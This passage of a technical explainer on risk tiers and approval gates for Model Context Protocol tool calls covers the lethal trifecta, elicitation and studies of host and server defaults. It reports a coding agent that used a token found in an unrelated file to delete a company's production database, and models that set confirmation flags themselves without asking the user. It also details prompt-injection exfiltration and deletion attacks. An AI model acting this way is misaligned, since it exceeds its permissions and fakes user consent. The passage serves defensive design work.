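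Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up an interest group in April 2026 to consider the proposals together. The charter lists the trust and sensitivity proposal as a draft, along with a broader set of annotations and a proposal for "preflight checks" before a tool runs. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. It has not decided whether annotations should be able to vary between calls, or whether a tool's results should carry them too. In the group's experimental repository, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, by kapil8811, offers code that a server could use to declare how sensitive its data is, where inputs and outputs go, and how severe an outcome could be. The July revision of the protocol lists no changes to the annotations.

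Jonathan Hefner, one of MCP's maintainers, objected to an early draft of the broader proposal because he could not see how the new annotations would change a client's behavior. Each of the present hints can change it, since a client can skip a dialog for a read-only tool or show a warning for a destructive one.

Richer annotations would also fail to establish whether the server can be trusted. A preflight check could distinguish a command that lists files from one that deletes them, but if the server supplies the answer, a dishonest operator can falsify it. Hungerford and colleagues distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. Where safety depends on an annotation being true, they recommend a control that does not rely on information from the server, such as a sandbox or a restriction on network access.

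### Reads that give data away

A read-only call can still do harm, because the read-only tier protects the integrity of data but not its confidentiality. Suppose the project folder contains a file of passwords. `read_file` returns them without changing the file, so the call counts as read-only. The passwords are now in the model's context, which the host sends to the company that runs the model, and a later call can copy them into a message. The user can change the passwords but cannot undo the disclosure.

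The simplest remedy is to keep such files out of any folder the tool can open. If that is impractical, the host can keep a list of sensitive paths and assign a `read_file` call to the high tier when its path is on the list.

Fetching a web page can leak data because the tool sends the page's address to the site's server. An agent that has read a confidential figure could follow an injected instruction to include the figure in the address, where the site's owner would see it. The tool's developer could still truthfully set `readOnlyHint` to true, because the tool modifies nothing. Only `openWorldHint` marks the risk, so a host that checks `readOnlyHint` alone would let the call run.

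Under the definitions above, a tool that can fetch any address belongs in the high tier. Web research would be tedious if a person had to confirm every page, so an organisation may prefer to limit the tool to a list of sites it is willing to reveal its requests to. It can then treat the tool as read-only.

### One tool with many effects

The MCP specification's page on tools includes an example, `execute_sql`, that takes a region and a free-text query in SQL, the standard database language. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a real tool of the same name for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A SELECT query returns rows, while a DROP statement can delete a whole table. A tool that accepts both must be in the high tier, even if the agent uses it only to look up sales figures. Google also charges queries to the project that the call specifies, so a very large query could be expensive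 even if it only reads.

Splitting the tool solves much of the problem. The developer can offer one tool that connects to the database with a read-only account and another whose account can also write. The reviewer can then place the first tool in the read-only tier, because the database rejects any change the model's query attempts. Checking that the query begins with SELECT would be weaker, since in many database systems such a query can call a function that changes data.

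### The lethal trifecta

The cases so far concern one tool at a time. Hungerford and colleagues use a mail search, `search_emails`, to show that a tool's risk can also depend on the other tools in the session. They draw on the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, and
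- the ability to communicate with the outside.

An agent that can read private data, process untrusted content and communicate externally is open to data theft, because a prompt injection in the untrusted content can lead it to find private data and send it out.

`search_emails` alone supplies two of the three capabilities, because a mailbox is private and strangers can write to it. If the agent's only other tool is a calculator, an injected instruction can't make it send the mail anywhere. Once the user connects a server with `send_message`, the agent has all three capabilities, although neither tool has changed and their annotations are as accurate as before.

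This can be put more exactly. Let *L*(*t*) be the set of capabilities that a tool *t* contributes. A session with tools *t*₁, …, *tₙ* has the trifecta if

*L*(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*tₙ*) = {private data, untrusted content, outside communication}.

The union can only grow as the user adds tools, and MCP makes it easy to add them from several servers, so reviewing one server cannot show that a session is safe. An unrestricted `run_command` provides all three capabilities on its own. Hungerford and colleagues mention a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. In their view, the attack depended on the code tool.

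Fixed tiers give some protection here. `send_message` is rated high in every session, so the host would stop the outgoing message even if it had let the mail search run automatically. The protection fails if data can leave through a low-tier tool, such as a web fetch that the host treats as read-only.

A host can close this gap by letting the tier depend on what has happened in the session. Hungerford and colleagues quote a commenter on Willison's newsletter who proposed treating a session as tainted once the agent has seen untrusted content. The host would then block any action that could send data out, or require a person to approve it. Under this rule, a web fetch might be read-only at the start of a session and high after the agent has opened a stranger's e-mail. The drawback is that useful agents read untrusted material early and often. An assistant that answers customers' mail would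 taint its session with the first message, and the rule would then block every outgoing call or require approval for it.

The trifecta also tests only for data theft. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, untrusted text and a tool that could delete were enough to make the agents delete the tax records, without sending anything to anyone.

### Fixed tiers and tiers computed for each call

When a reviewer assigns tiers at approval time, colleagues can read, dispute and correct the list before anything runs. Each tool is always treated the same way, so users learn when to expect a question, and a tester can confirm that the host asks it. The host also stores the tiers before the model reads any document, so text in a file can't lower them. To preserve this protection, the host should pin the tier along with the tool instead of rereading it from the server's current hints. A fixed list also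 makes simple restrictions possible, such as GitHub's read-only mode, which Hungerford and colleagues report that about 17% of users turn on.

But a fixed tier can't reflect what is known only during the session, such as the arguments, the sensitivity of the data and the other tools in use. It also doesn't reflect how many items are affected. Anyone can reopen one wrongly closed ticket in seconds, but sorting out 200 may take a day. And because a fixed tier has to reflect the worst possible call, the host has to ask about even harmless uses of `run_command`.

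A host can instead compute tier(*t*, *a*) for each call from its arguments. This works well when the deciding argument is short and structured. For example, a host might treat a message as mutating rather than high if the address belongs to the user's own company, because the message reaches no outsider. Ordinary code can check the address against a list that the operator maintains, as Mellafe Zuvic's gate did for payout accounts.

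To compute a tier for `run_command` from its arguments, the host would have to interpret a programming language. One line can contain several commands, and a harmless-looking program can start another. Anyone who can influence the arguments can also influence the tier, so an attacker will look for a dangerous command that the rule classifies as safe. If a second model classifies the commands instead, injected text in the arguments may cause it to misclassify them too.

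Wrongly lowering a call's risk tier lets a dangerous call run without asking the user, which is worse than the one unnecessary question caused by wrongly raising it. A host can therefore combine the methods by starting from the fixed tier and lowering it only when its code recognises the entire call, such as one exact command with no variable parts. It can raise the tier much more freely, for instance when the path leads to a password file, when the session is tainted or when the agent is about to close its fiftieth ticket in a minute.

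## How a tier gates a call, and who asks the user

A tier takes effect only when the gate, a program outside the model, acts on it. The gate allows each call, refuses it, or holds it until a person decides.

### The gate as an algorithm

When the model writes a call, a gate can work through these steps:

1. Find the tool in the list of approved tools. If it is missing, or its definition no longer matches the stored hash, deny the call.
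2. Look up the tool's stored tier. If it has none, use high.
3. Check the arguments against the policy. If the policy forbids them, deny the call. If they justify a different tier, use that tier for this call only.
4. Allow a read-only call. Allow a mutating call within set limits, such as 20 changes an hour, and ask beyond them. Ask about every high call.
5. To ask, show the call to a person and wait. Allow it only if the person accepts. A refusal, a closed dialog, a timeout or an error means deny.

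The policy check comes before the question to the user because a user should not be able to approve something the organisation has ruled out. This order also avoids asking questions whose answers would make no difference.

The table shows what happens to some calls from the office assistant's three tools.

| Call | Stored tier | Argument check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, price list | read-only | The path is in the project folder. | allow |
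| `read_file`, password file | read-only | The path is on the sensitive list, so the tier rises to high. | ask |
| `send_message`, the customer | high | The policy has no objection. | ask |
| `send_message`, a blocked address | high | The policy forbids the address. | deny |
| `run_command`, one exact command that lists the folder | high | The host recognises the whole command, so the tier falls to read-only. | allow |
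| `run_command`, any other command | high | The host does not recognise it. | ask |

The user therefore sees one dialog for the question about the annual licence, just before the price goes to the customer. If the assistant runs overnight with nobody at the screen, the message does not go out.

Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* describes a simpler gate, in a playground where developers build tools and try them in a chat. Each tool has a single flag that sets whether every call needs approval or none does. The playground also rates tools by risk from L0 to L5, and by default requires approval for any tool a developer creates above L0. A single flag is easier to understand than three tiers, but the user has to approve small reversible changes as often as irreversible ones.

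The gate also has to report a refusal to the model, which might otherwise treat the missing result as an error and try again. In the playground's chat, the model receives a message that the user declined, that the tool did not run, and that the model should not repeat the call for this request. If the model proposed several calls at once, the ones the user approved still run.

### Why the rule must sit outside the model

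A developer could instead write the rule into the model's instructions, for example "ask before you delete anything". Prompt injection is one reason not to rely on such a rule, which can also fail when there is no attacker.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single call to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and its backups, and PocketOS's customers lost reservations. The founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, said the agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated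 file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions.

Writing on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main points. He says the agent found a long-lived token on disk and sent its request to an older API, which deleted the volume at once. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Early coverage reported that PocketOS had restored only part of its data. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

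The agent did have a written rule. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's reply when PocketOS asked for an explanation, in which it cites an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards. But the rule's wording shows a general weakness, because deleting a storage volume is not a git command and the model had to decide whether the rule covered it. Crane concluded in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

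Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) make the same case for company software in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*. They argue that if the model has to interpret a rule, compliance remains probabilistic and hard to audit. Their agent, IBM's CUGA, acts by writing short programs. Before a program runs, ordinary code scans it for sensitive tools and pauses if it finds one. In their demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and a filter on the wording of requests blocks this. They then suppose that an attacker rephrases a request to get past the filter. The agent writes code to drop a database, but the scan stops it and asks a person for approval, because the scan checks for the tool and not the wording of the request. They report large gains in completed tasks from their policies as a whole, but they do not measure how many harmful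 calls the approval step prevents.

### Host, server, proxy and resource

A gate can only stop calls that pass through it. There are four usual places for one:

| Place | What it can check | How it can ask a person | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Each call it forwards, with the user's request and the session so far | Directly | Calls from other hosts |
| Server | Its own tools' arguments and the current state of the data | Through the host, or on a web page of its own | The user's request, and whether the host asked |
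| Proxy | Calls from every host and server connected through it | Through the host or its own screen | Calls that bypass it |
| Resource | Each request for the data, from any program | Usually it cannot | Why the program wants the data |

The host is the natural place to ask for consent because it already interacts with the user and has the user's request. The server is better placed to check facts, such as whether ticket 42 is still at version 7. Under the Model Context Protocol's page on tools, servers MUST validate all inputs and implement proper access controls, while hosts only SHOULD ask the user for confirmation. The page also advises servers that use identifiers, such as a shopping basket number, to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use them. Being authenticated and knowing the number should not be enough to get access.

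A proxy helps when an organisation uses servers it did not write. Spring AI Community's playground cannot check whether such a server requests approval before it acts, so it wraps the outside tool in its own tool and sets the approval flag on the wrapper. A declined call then never reaches the outside server. When the playground's own chat calls the wrapped tool, a dialog appears, and when another application calls it, the playground requests approval through that application. The chat also reaches its tools through the playground's server, so the server identifies the chat by name and skips the second approval request.

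The last check is at the resource itself. Google Cloud lets administrators write deny policies, which override any permission a user or program has. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes an attribute for these policies, `tool.isReadOnly`, which is true if the tool only reads data. The sample policy refuses a tool call if this condition holds:

`api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false`

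The first `false` is the default when the attribute is missing, so the policy also blocks tools without a read-only annotation. An administrator can apply it to a project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation, and can write a rule for a single application. The policy applies regardless of the host's settings or the model. But it cannot prompt a user for approval, so it blocks legitimate changes as well as harmful ones. It suits production data that agents should never alter.

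The PocketOS case shows why gating calls in one place is not enough. The agent used a token it had found to call Railway's interface. A gate on a set of approved MCP tools would not have applied to that request unless it also covered the tool the agent used to send it. Google's sample policy has a similar limit, because it governs permission to make MCP tool calls, and a program with a stolen token might not use MCP. A token valid only for web domains would have stopped the deletion however the agent sent it. Railway's 48-hour delay lets the call through but makes the deletion reversible for two days, which moves it from the high tier towards mutating.

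### How a server asks through the host

A server that needs an answer from the user can use elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the host shows a message and some simple fields, and sends the answers back to the server. In URL mode, the host asks the user for permission to open a web page, where the user deals with the server directly. In both modes, the host returns "accept" if the user agreed, "decline" if the user refused, or "cancel" if the user closed the question without choosing.

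Before the 2026-07-28 revision, the server sent its question to the client in the middle of a call and kept a connection open until the answer came. This was awkward for services that spread requests over many machines. Supabase, a database company, says in Model Context Protocol's release post that this made elicitation hard to support. It now plans to use the new form to confirm queries that would delete data.

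Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the replacement. The server ends the first request with a result of type `input_required`, and the client puts the question to the user and repeats the original call with the answer attached. If the message server wanted confirmation for the office assistant's e-mail, its reply could be:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
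  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_send": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Send this message to customer@example.com?",
          "requestedSchema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-string"
  }
}
```

The form has no fields, so the user only has to accept or decline. After the user accepts, the client sends a new request with a new number:

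```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "customer@example.com",
      "body": "The annual licence costs 1,200 euros."
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_send": { "action": "accept", "content": {} }
    },
    "requestState": "protected-string"
  }
}
```

The server puts whatever it needs into `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged, so the server does not have to store the first request. In the deployment example in Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, part of the documentation for its TypeScript kit, the tool's code starts again from the top. It returns the question on the first run, when there is no confirmation, and deploys the software on the second, when there is one.

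Because the server has already ended the first request without acting, nothing happens if the user walks away and no second request comes. The specification requires the server to treat the `requestState` in the second request as if an attacker had written it, and to protect it cryptographically if it affects authorisation. It also recommends a short expiry time and a check that the repeated call matches the one the user saw. Someone could still use an answer twice before the expiry time, so a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

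An "accept" does not prove that a person agreed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the client in the Python kit passes each question to a function supplied by the application's developer, then repeats the call with the function's answer. A developer could supply a function that always accepts, and the server would receive the same "accept" as it would from a person. In URL mode the user answers on the server's own page, so the server does not rely on the host to report the answer. This gives better evidence, but the user has to leave the application for every confirmation.

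### Failing open and failing closed

Some hosts don't support elicitation. A client that does must declare this on every request, and a server must not send a question that the client has not declared it can handle. The server therefore knows when a call arrives whether it can ask the user. If it can't ask, it can either fail open and run the call anyway, or fail closed and refuse. Yao and colleagues point out that the specification does not say which to do.

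Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for dropping a whole database asks the user first when the host allows it and otherwise proceeds. Four of the hosts they examined, including the coding assistant Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK, by default neither relay such questions nor ask the user themselves, so the tool drops the database without anyone's agreement. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many clients don't.

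Spring AI Community's gate fails closed. It assumes a refusal if the client doesn't support elicitation, the connection drops, an error occurs or the chat dialog goes unanswered for two minutes. Hosts that run unattended must also either refuse or allow calls that no user can approve. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Codex refused a deletion when it ran without a user, because no one could approve it. Crush, another coding agent, asks in normal use but approves calls automatically in non-interactive runs.

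For a high-tier call, failing closed is the safer default because the user can repeat a refused call but may not be able to reverse one that ran. The drawback is that a strict server may refuse a call that the user approved in the host a moment earlier.

### How servers confirm destructive tools

Yao and colleagues measured how often a model needs a person's approval to call a destructive tool. They count a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which is close to the definition of the high tier.

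Yao and colleagues started from the 29,242 GitHub repositories listed in the official MCP registry. Of these, 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From that group, they sampled the 200 with the most stars and 800 drawn at random from the rest. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. They then drew 366 of the flagged tools, and two language models from different companies independently classified each one, with a third to settle disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive.

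The classification has five levels, T0 to T4, which describe how a server confirms a call and not how risky the call is:

| Level | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Runs the call, with no confirmation and no destructive annotation | 70% |
| T1 | Runs the call, but marks the tool as destructive | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
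| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the call | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between T0 and T1 is much less certain, since the interval for T0 alone runs from 43% to 88%.

The 90% figure depends heavily on a correction. The program that flagged tools missed 265 of the 319 destructive ones in 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues had checked in full, and they added these to the estimate. Leaving out any one of these repositories gives a result between 87% and 91%, so the figure does not depend on one unusual project. The models' labels also seem sound. Two people classified 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on the confirmation level of 58. However,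 the models counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

Servers that use elicitation are rare, so Yao and colleagues read all 36 repositories in the sample that mention it. They found 168 destructive tools that ask the user by default. If the host cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools do not run, 30 run anyway, and the other 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead.

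### Confirmation flags that the model can set

A typical T2 tool has an extra argument such as `confirm`. The server rejects any call where `confirm` is false and returns a message that the argument must be true. The developer presumably hopes that the model will ask the user before setting `confirm` to true.

Yao and colleagues tested this in their injection experiment, in which a list of notes contained an instruction to delete a second note. Besides the server that only marked its delete tool as destructive, they used one that required `confirm=true`. Each model had 80 runs with each of three set-ups. For the four models that ever obeyed, the 479 deletions break down as follows:

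| Set-up | Deletions in 320 runs |
|---|---|
| Destructive annotation only | 180 |
| Flag required, injected text does not mention it | 127 |
| Flag required, injected text mentions it | 172 |

The flag prevented some deletions, but only when the attacker did not mention it. Even then, models that attempted the deletion set the flag themselves and succeeded in 127 of 169 runs. The flag would barely hinder an attacker who has read the server's public documentation.

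The results varied far more between models than between agent kits. GPT-4o-mini deleted the note in 215 of 240 runs and Gemma 4 26B in 10, while each of the four kits carried out between 105 and 126 deletions. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted every injection. But when the user asked it to delete a note, it set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without asking the user.

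The model writes such a flag together with the rest of the call, so the flag is not consent. Injected text that leads the model to choose the wrong note can also lead it to confirm that choice. One note in the experiment even contained a claim that the owner had already confirmed. The flag could reflect the user's decision if the model had asked first, but the server can't tell whether it did. The same applies when a server returns a preview with a code and runs the call once the model sends the code back. The code shows that the host received the preview, but not that a person read it.

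A preview can still help a model notice its own mistake, so developers don't need to remove these features. But a gate should not count them as approval. In the algorithm above, the answer in step 5 must come from a person through a channel that the model cannot write to.

### What hosts do by default

If servers rarely ask for approval, users depend on the host to do it. Of the 41 open-source hosts Yao and colleagues examined, 32 have no default approval step, and seven ask before ordinary MCP calls, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and the editor Zed. Codex decides from the tool's annotations, and Qwen Code lets a language model judge each call. In the other 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the hosts that ask do so anyway and the rest ignore the mark. Developers therefore usually can't rely on `destructiveHint: true` to show users a warning.

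Seven of the 16 agent kits have an approval option that is off by default, and five more let developers add their own check before each call. Only six of the 32 show elicitation questions to the user by default, so with the other 26, a server that fails open runs its destructive calls without approval.

A larger study reached a similar result using a different method. For *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 applications from GitHub that use MCP servers and had a language model classify each one's code. They found that 37.2% use call-time consent, blocking a tool call until the user answers, while 77.2% use compile-time approval, letting the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. One application in five has neither, so the model can run any connected tool, although most of these applications keep a log.

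Majeed and colleagues checked 30 of the automatic classifications by hand and found 96.5% of the labels correct. Their 37.2% is close to the 8 of 25 finished applications (32%) in which Yao and colleagues found a rule-based approval step, but Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues traced what happens in a fresh installation. Majeed and colleagues cite the chat application 5ire as one that asks before each call, but Yao and colleagues record no approval step in it by default. A setting that is off at first, or a change between versions, could explain the difference. The samples also differ, since Majeed and colleagues included small projects with as few as ten stars and Yao and colleagues chose popular ones.

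### Pairs of tools and applications

Whether a person sees a destructive call depends on both the host and the server, so Yao and colleagues worked out what would happen by default for each pairing of their 269 destructive tools with a host. With the 25 finished applications, 60.7% of pairs have no enforced human approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9% of pairs, the server prompts the user in 2.9%, and the server refuses the call in 0.4%. In most of the remaining pairs, Qwen Code judges the call automatically.

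Whether a call needs approval depends almost entirely on the host's default. Sixteen of the 25 applications, or 64%, have no approval step, and the servers' own precautions reduce that by only about three percentage points. The result therefore depends on which applications are sampled. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share without approval fell to 47.5%, though they relied on documentation, not code, for those products' behaviour. With all 41 open-source hosts, including the agent kits, the share is 74.9%.

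These are shares of pairs rather than of users or calls, so an application with a million users counts as much as one with a thousand, and some pairs may never occur in practice. The figures also describe default settings, which a company can tighten and a user can loosen by clicking "always allow". They show whether a question appears but don't measure whether anyone reads it.

### What a change of defaults would do

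Yao and colleagues then calculated how three changes would affect the 25 applications. The last column covers tools their program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, so it gives a rough idea of how many questions would be unnecessary.

| Change | Destructive pairs without approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
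| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool's annotations call it safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal support for elicitation would achieve little, because most servers never request user input. Wider use by server developers would matter more, and the new form makes elicitation easier to use.

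Hosts would close most of the gap if they asked the user before each call unless the tool's annotations mark it as read-only or non-destructive. This rule follows the protocol's defaults. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools annotated as safe. The true figure is probably higher, since including the tools that the program missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. The calculation also assumes honest servers. Hosts could exempt only read-only tools, which would catch those wrongly marked non-destructive, but users would then see even more questions. Under the first rule, they would already be asked about 82.6% of the harmless pairs, and people pay less attention as the number of questions grows.

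If every destructive tool failed closed, no pair would run without approval, but 71% would end in a refusal because most hosts do not relay the question to the user. Across all 41 hosts, in 14.4% of pairs the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved through the host. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when nobody has asked the user. The server would have to trust this declaration, just as a host now has to trust the server's annotations. If the host is honest, the declaration would prevent refusals of calls the user has already approved. Until the protocol has such a declaration, they advise application developers to switch on approval in the application itself, because the connected tools rarely provide it.

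## Free-text parameters in messaging and terminal tools

A gate that checks each call has to distinguish acceptable arguments from harmful ones, which is hard when an argument can be any string. `send_message(to, body)` has two such free-text parameters, and `run_command(command)` has one. A rule based on the tool's name applies equally to every message. The input schema only requires the address and body to be strings, so a price quotation and the contents of a password file both pass.

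Santos-Grueiro compared a schema check with a check on where values came from, using 192 fixed test cases in which an attacker had written some of the text the agent read. The schema check prevented calls to malicious tools, but the attacker's values still reached fields such as the recipient or the approval status, and the unauthorised action ran in every case. When the check also required each protected value to come from a source authorised to set it, no unauthorised actions ran, and legitimate actions still ran.

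### From a file to an interpreter

In the office example, `read_file` brings a sentence planted in a file into the model's context, and the model may copy or follow it when it writes a string argument. The server then passes that string to another program, which interprets it by its own rules.

The host sends the request to the server as JSON, which encodes quotation marks and line breaks so that text in the body cannot change the address field. This protection ends when the server decodes the string and passes it on. A semicolon is an ordinary character in JSON, but in a command line it ends one command and starts another. Similarly, a web address in a message is only text until a chat application turns it into a link.

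Programmers have long faced a similar problem with web forms, where a visitor's input can change the meaning of a database query. They usually prevent this by writing the query in advance and marking the input as data, which works because they know which part is the query and which is the input. When a model writes the whole string, the server has no such boundary to enforce.

### Command strings and argument lists

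`run_command` usually passes its string to a shell, a program that executes text commands. One string can run several commands, send output to a file or insert the value of a variable, so calls to this one tool can fall into any risk tier.

A developer might try to limit the tool by allowing only lines that begin with a harmless command. `echo` seems a safe choice because it only prints the text that follows it. Yet all three of these lines satisfy the rule:

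| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `echo hello` | Prints "hello". |
| `echo hello > notes.txt` | Replaces the contents of `notes.txt` with "hello". |
| `echo hello; date` | Prints "hello", then runs a second program, which prints the date. |

The shell interprets the `>` and the semicolon before `echo` starts, so a rule about the first word doesn't restrict them. The developer could also forbid these two characters, but shells have many other special forms, so a list of forbidden characters could easily be incomplete.

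It is safer to do without the shell. The host starts a fixed program directly and gives it a list of separate arguments:

```json
["echo", "hello", ">", "notes.txt"]
```

This prints "hello > notes.txt" and does not change notes.txt, because no shell interprets the `>`. Argument lists also prevent ordinary mistakes, such as a shell splitting an unquoted file name with a space into two names.

An argument list fixes where each argument begins and ends, but the program still interprets the arguments. `["sort", "prices.txt"]` prints the lines of a file in order, while `["sort", "-o", "prices.txt", "prices.txt"]` overwrites the file with the sorted lines. A rule that allows `sort` therefore has to cover its options too. The developer can restrict the model further by offering a tool `sort_file(path)`, whose code supplies the program and its options and checks that the path is in the project folder.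 The code should also put `--` before the path so that `sort` doesn't treat a file name that begins with a hyphen as an option.

In Santos-Grueiro's design, Context-to-Execution Integrity, trusted code builds the argument list. It also sets the working folder and environment settings, which can determine which program a name refers to. Separate rules restrict the command's access to files, the network and other processes. Shell strings taken from untrusted text do not run. Developers often combine several programs in one line, but an agent limited to argument lists has to run them one at a time or ask for a tool that combines them.

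### The parts of a message

A message has at least four parts that need different checks, although a simple tool may put three of them in one string.

| Part | What happens to it | A check that code can make |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The mail system delivers to this address. | Is it on a list, or did the user choose it? |
| Body | A person or another agent reads it. | May this recipient see the files it draws on? |
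| Link | The recipient opens it, or an application fetches it for a preview. | Is the site on a list, and is the full address one the operator wrote? |
| Attachment | The recipient opens the file. | Is this file approved for this recipient? |

Separate fields for links and attachments make these checks possible. The server must also remove or reject web addresses in the body, or the model could put a link there instead. Recipients can be harder to check than they appear, because a single address may be a mailing list that reaches hundreds of people, and its membership can change after the check.

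An agent can leak private data even when it writes to the correct recipient. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug an application and e-mail a report to a teammate. An instruction planted in a log file leads the agent to add the contents of a settings file, which may hold passwords. A list of approved addresses does not prevent this leak, because the e-mail still goes to the teammate the user named.

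A message can also deceive someone in the user's name. If a line in the price list leads the office assistant to add false bank details below the price, the customer receives them in a reply to her own question, from an address she knows. Technical checks on the sender do not help, because the message comes from the company's account. Planted text can also deceive the user, even if the agent sends no message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a document containing a fake system notice that asks the reader to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarises the document could repeat the notice to the user, who might follow it.

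If the recipient is another agent, it may treat the text as an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

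Santos-Grueiro allows untrusted text in a comment or report but treats it as untrusted again when another agent, program or memory system reads it. A comment field does not count as harmless if its contents can trigger a chat command or an automated workflow.

### Closed sets, typed fields and chosen recipients

The simplest defence is to accept fewer strings. A ticket status can be a choice from a list, a price can be a number, and a recipient can be an entry in the customer database. This rules out bad values and limits how much information an attacker can send out. A call with *n* possible sets of arguments can convey at most log₂ *n* bits. The narrow tool `send_price(customer, product)`, with its 600 possible calls, conveys at most log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2 bits. A message body of 2,000 printable characters can convey about 2,000 × log₂ 95 ≈ 13,000 bits.

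The limit applies to each call, so an attacker could spread the information over several calls. A random password of twelve characters contains about 79 bits and would fit into nine calls to `send_price`. Capping the number of calls therefore makes the restriction on their arguments more effective. Tallam and Miller point out that even a fixed request can leak information, because a program can send it as many times as a secret number, and anyone who counts the requests learns the number.

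The host can also take the choice of recipient away from the model. The user picks the customer in the application before the agent opens any file, and code fills in the `to` field. Text in the price list can still affect the message body, but it can't change the recipient. This doesn't work when the address is only in the letter the agent has to read, unless the host asks the user to confirm the address or finds it in the customer database.

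All this assumes an honest tool developer. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes an attack in which a malicious tool declares a parameter it does not need. The agent fills it in, and the information goes to the server. The argument fits the schema because the attacker wrote the schema. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests a check for this in its guidance on WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents in the browser. A second model, which typically does not see untrusted content, compares the tool's name and arguments with the user's request and allows personal data only where the tool strictly needs it. The guidance classifies this check as a probabilistic defence because a model performs it.

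### Sandboxes and network limits

When a terminal tool has to accept any command, a sandbox without network access gives a stronger guarantee than a text filter, because it does not depend on recognising dangerous commands in advance.

Many tasks need some network access, for instance to download software. The operator can allow only the necessary sites, but a site that offers downloads may also accept uploads. Allowing access only to a read-only copy of the software collection, or using a proxy that permits only downloads, is safer. Chrome for Developers similarly recommends that browser agents should be able to interact only with sites relevant to the user's task.

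A sandbox offers less protection with messaging tools, because they exist to send data out. Tallam and Miller observe that if a sandbox permits e-mail, an injected prompt can still make the model send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The operating system cannot distinguish that message from a legitimate one.

### CaMeL

A system can also record each value's provenance (where it came from) and decide from that how the value may be used. For agents, this approach gained attention with CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that it broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection.

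CaMeL gives the work to two models. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe how a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in the language Python, without seeing any of the data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the customer's address is in her letter, the program for the office assistant might look like this in simplified form:

```python
letter  = read_file("letter.txt")
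address = extract(letter, "the sender's e-mail address")
prices  = read_file("prices.txt")
price   = extract(prices, "the annual licence price")
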